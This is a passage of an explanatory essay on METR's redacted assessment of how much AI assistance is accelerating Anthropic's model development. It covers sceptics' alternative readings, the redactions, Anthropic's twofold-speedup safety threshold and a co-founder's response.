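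Other sceptics suspect a one-time jump. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, reportedly belongs to a new tier of larger models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests that it may have had more compute than the company's trend would predict, in which case progress could slow again when compute returns to trend. The essay reports finding no reliable compute estimates. It also warns that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to Epoch AI's, so a score from the company's own index could look too high beside public ones. Ramez Naam, a writer who doubts that an intelligence explosion is under way, tried to avoid this problem by using a Claude Opus model as a common reference point to convert Mythos Preview's score to the public scale.

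dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump with Mythos fits the data well if the slope afterwards is also 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump alone doesn't fit, and dprkay accepts METR's argument on that point. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump from a larger model doesn't repeat by itself. At 1.63 times the old pace, Anthropic would make about 20 months of earlier progress in a year instead of 23.

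### What Anthropic removed

The published evidence is not enough to confirm or rule out any of these readings. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than it would with an ordinary scientific paper.

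The missing parts are the most relevant to data and objectives. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems) lists the materials METR saw, including the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning and its improvements in data efficiency. With those figures, outsiders could see whether the company was getting more from its text, its rewards or something else.

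METR's 80% figure for AI assistance doesn't show whether data or objectives caused any acceleration, because AI assistance can improve both. An engineer who uses Claude to write a thousand practice tasks for reinforcement learning enlarges the training data, and one who uses it to find a better reward formula changes the objective. AI assistance could have had its whole effect through data, through objectives, or through neither.

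METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data that would prevent further gains over the next twelve months. This is evidence against an imminent shortage of training data, at least at one leading company. But METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting this conclusion too.

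Anthropic's own estimates had been slightly lower. Its public report in August put the effect of AI at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version had a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said publicly that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

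Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speedup in AI progress. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company crosses it when capabilities improve twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks it already has. The baseline matters here too, because comparing with the *fastest* earlier period is a stricter test than comparing with an average that may include a slow year.

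Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. He defended the redactions by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had commercial reasons to advertise fast progress and to hide its methods. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace in the coming weeks. Even a redacted version could settle part of the dispute if it gave the yearly growth of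 Anthropic's reinforcement-learning compute, since nostalgebraist's explanation requires a sharp rise in late 2025.
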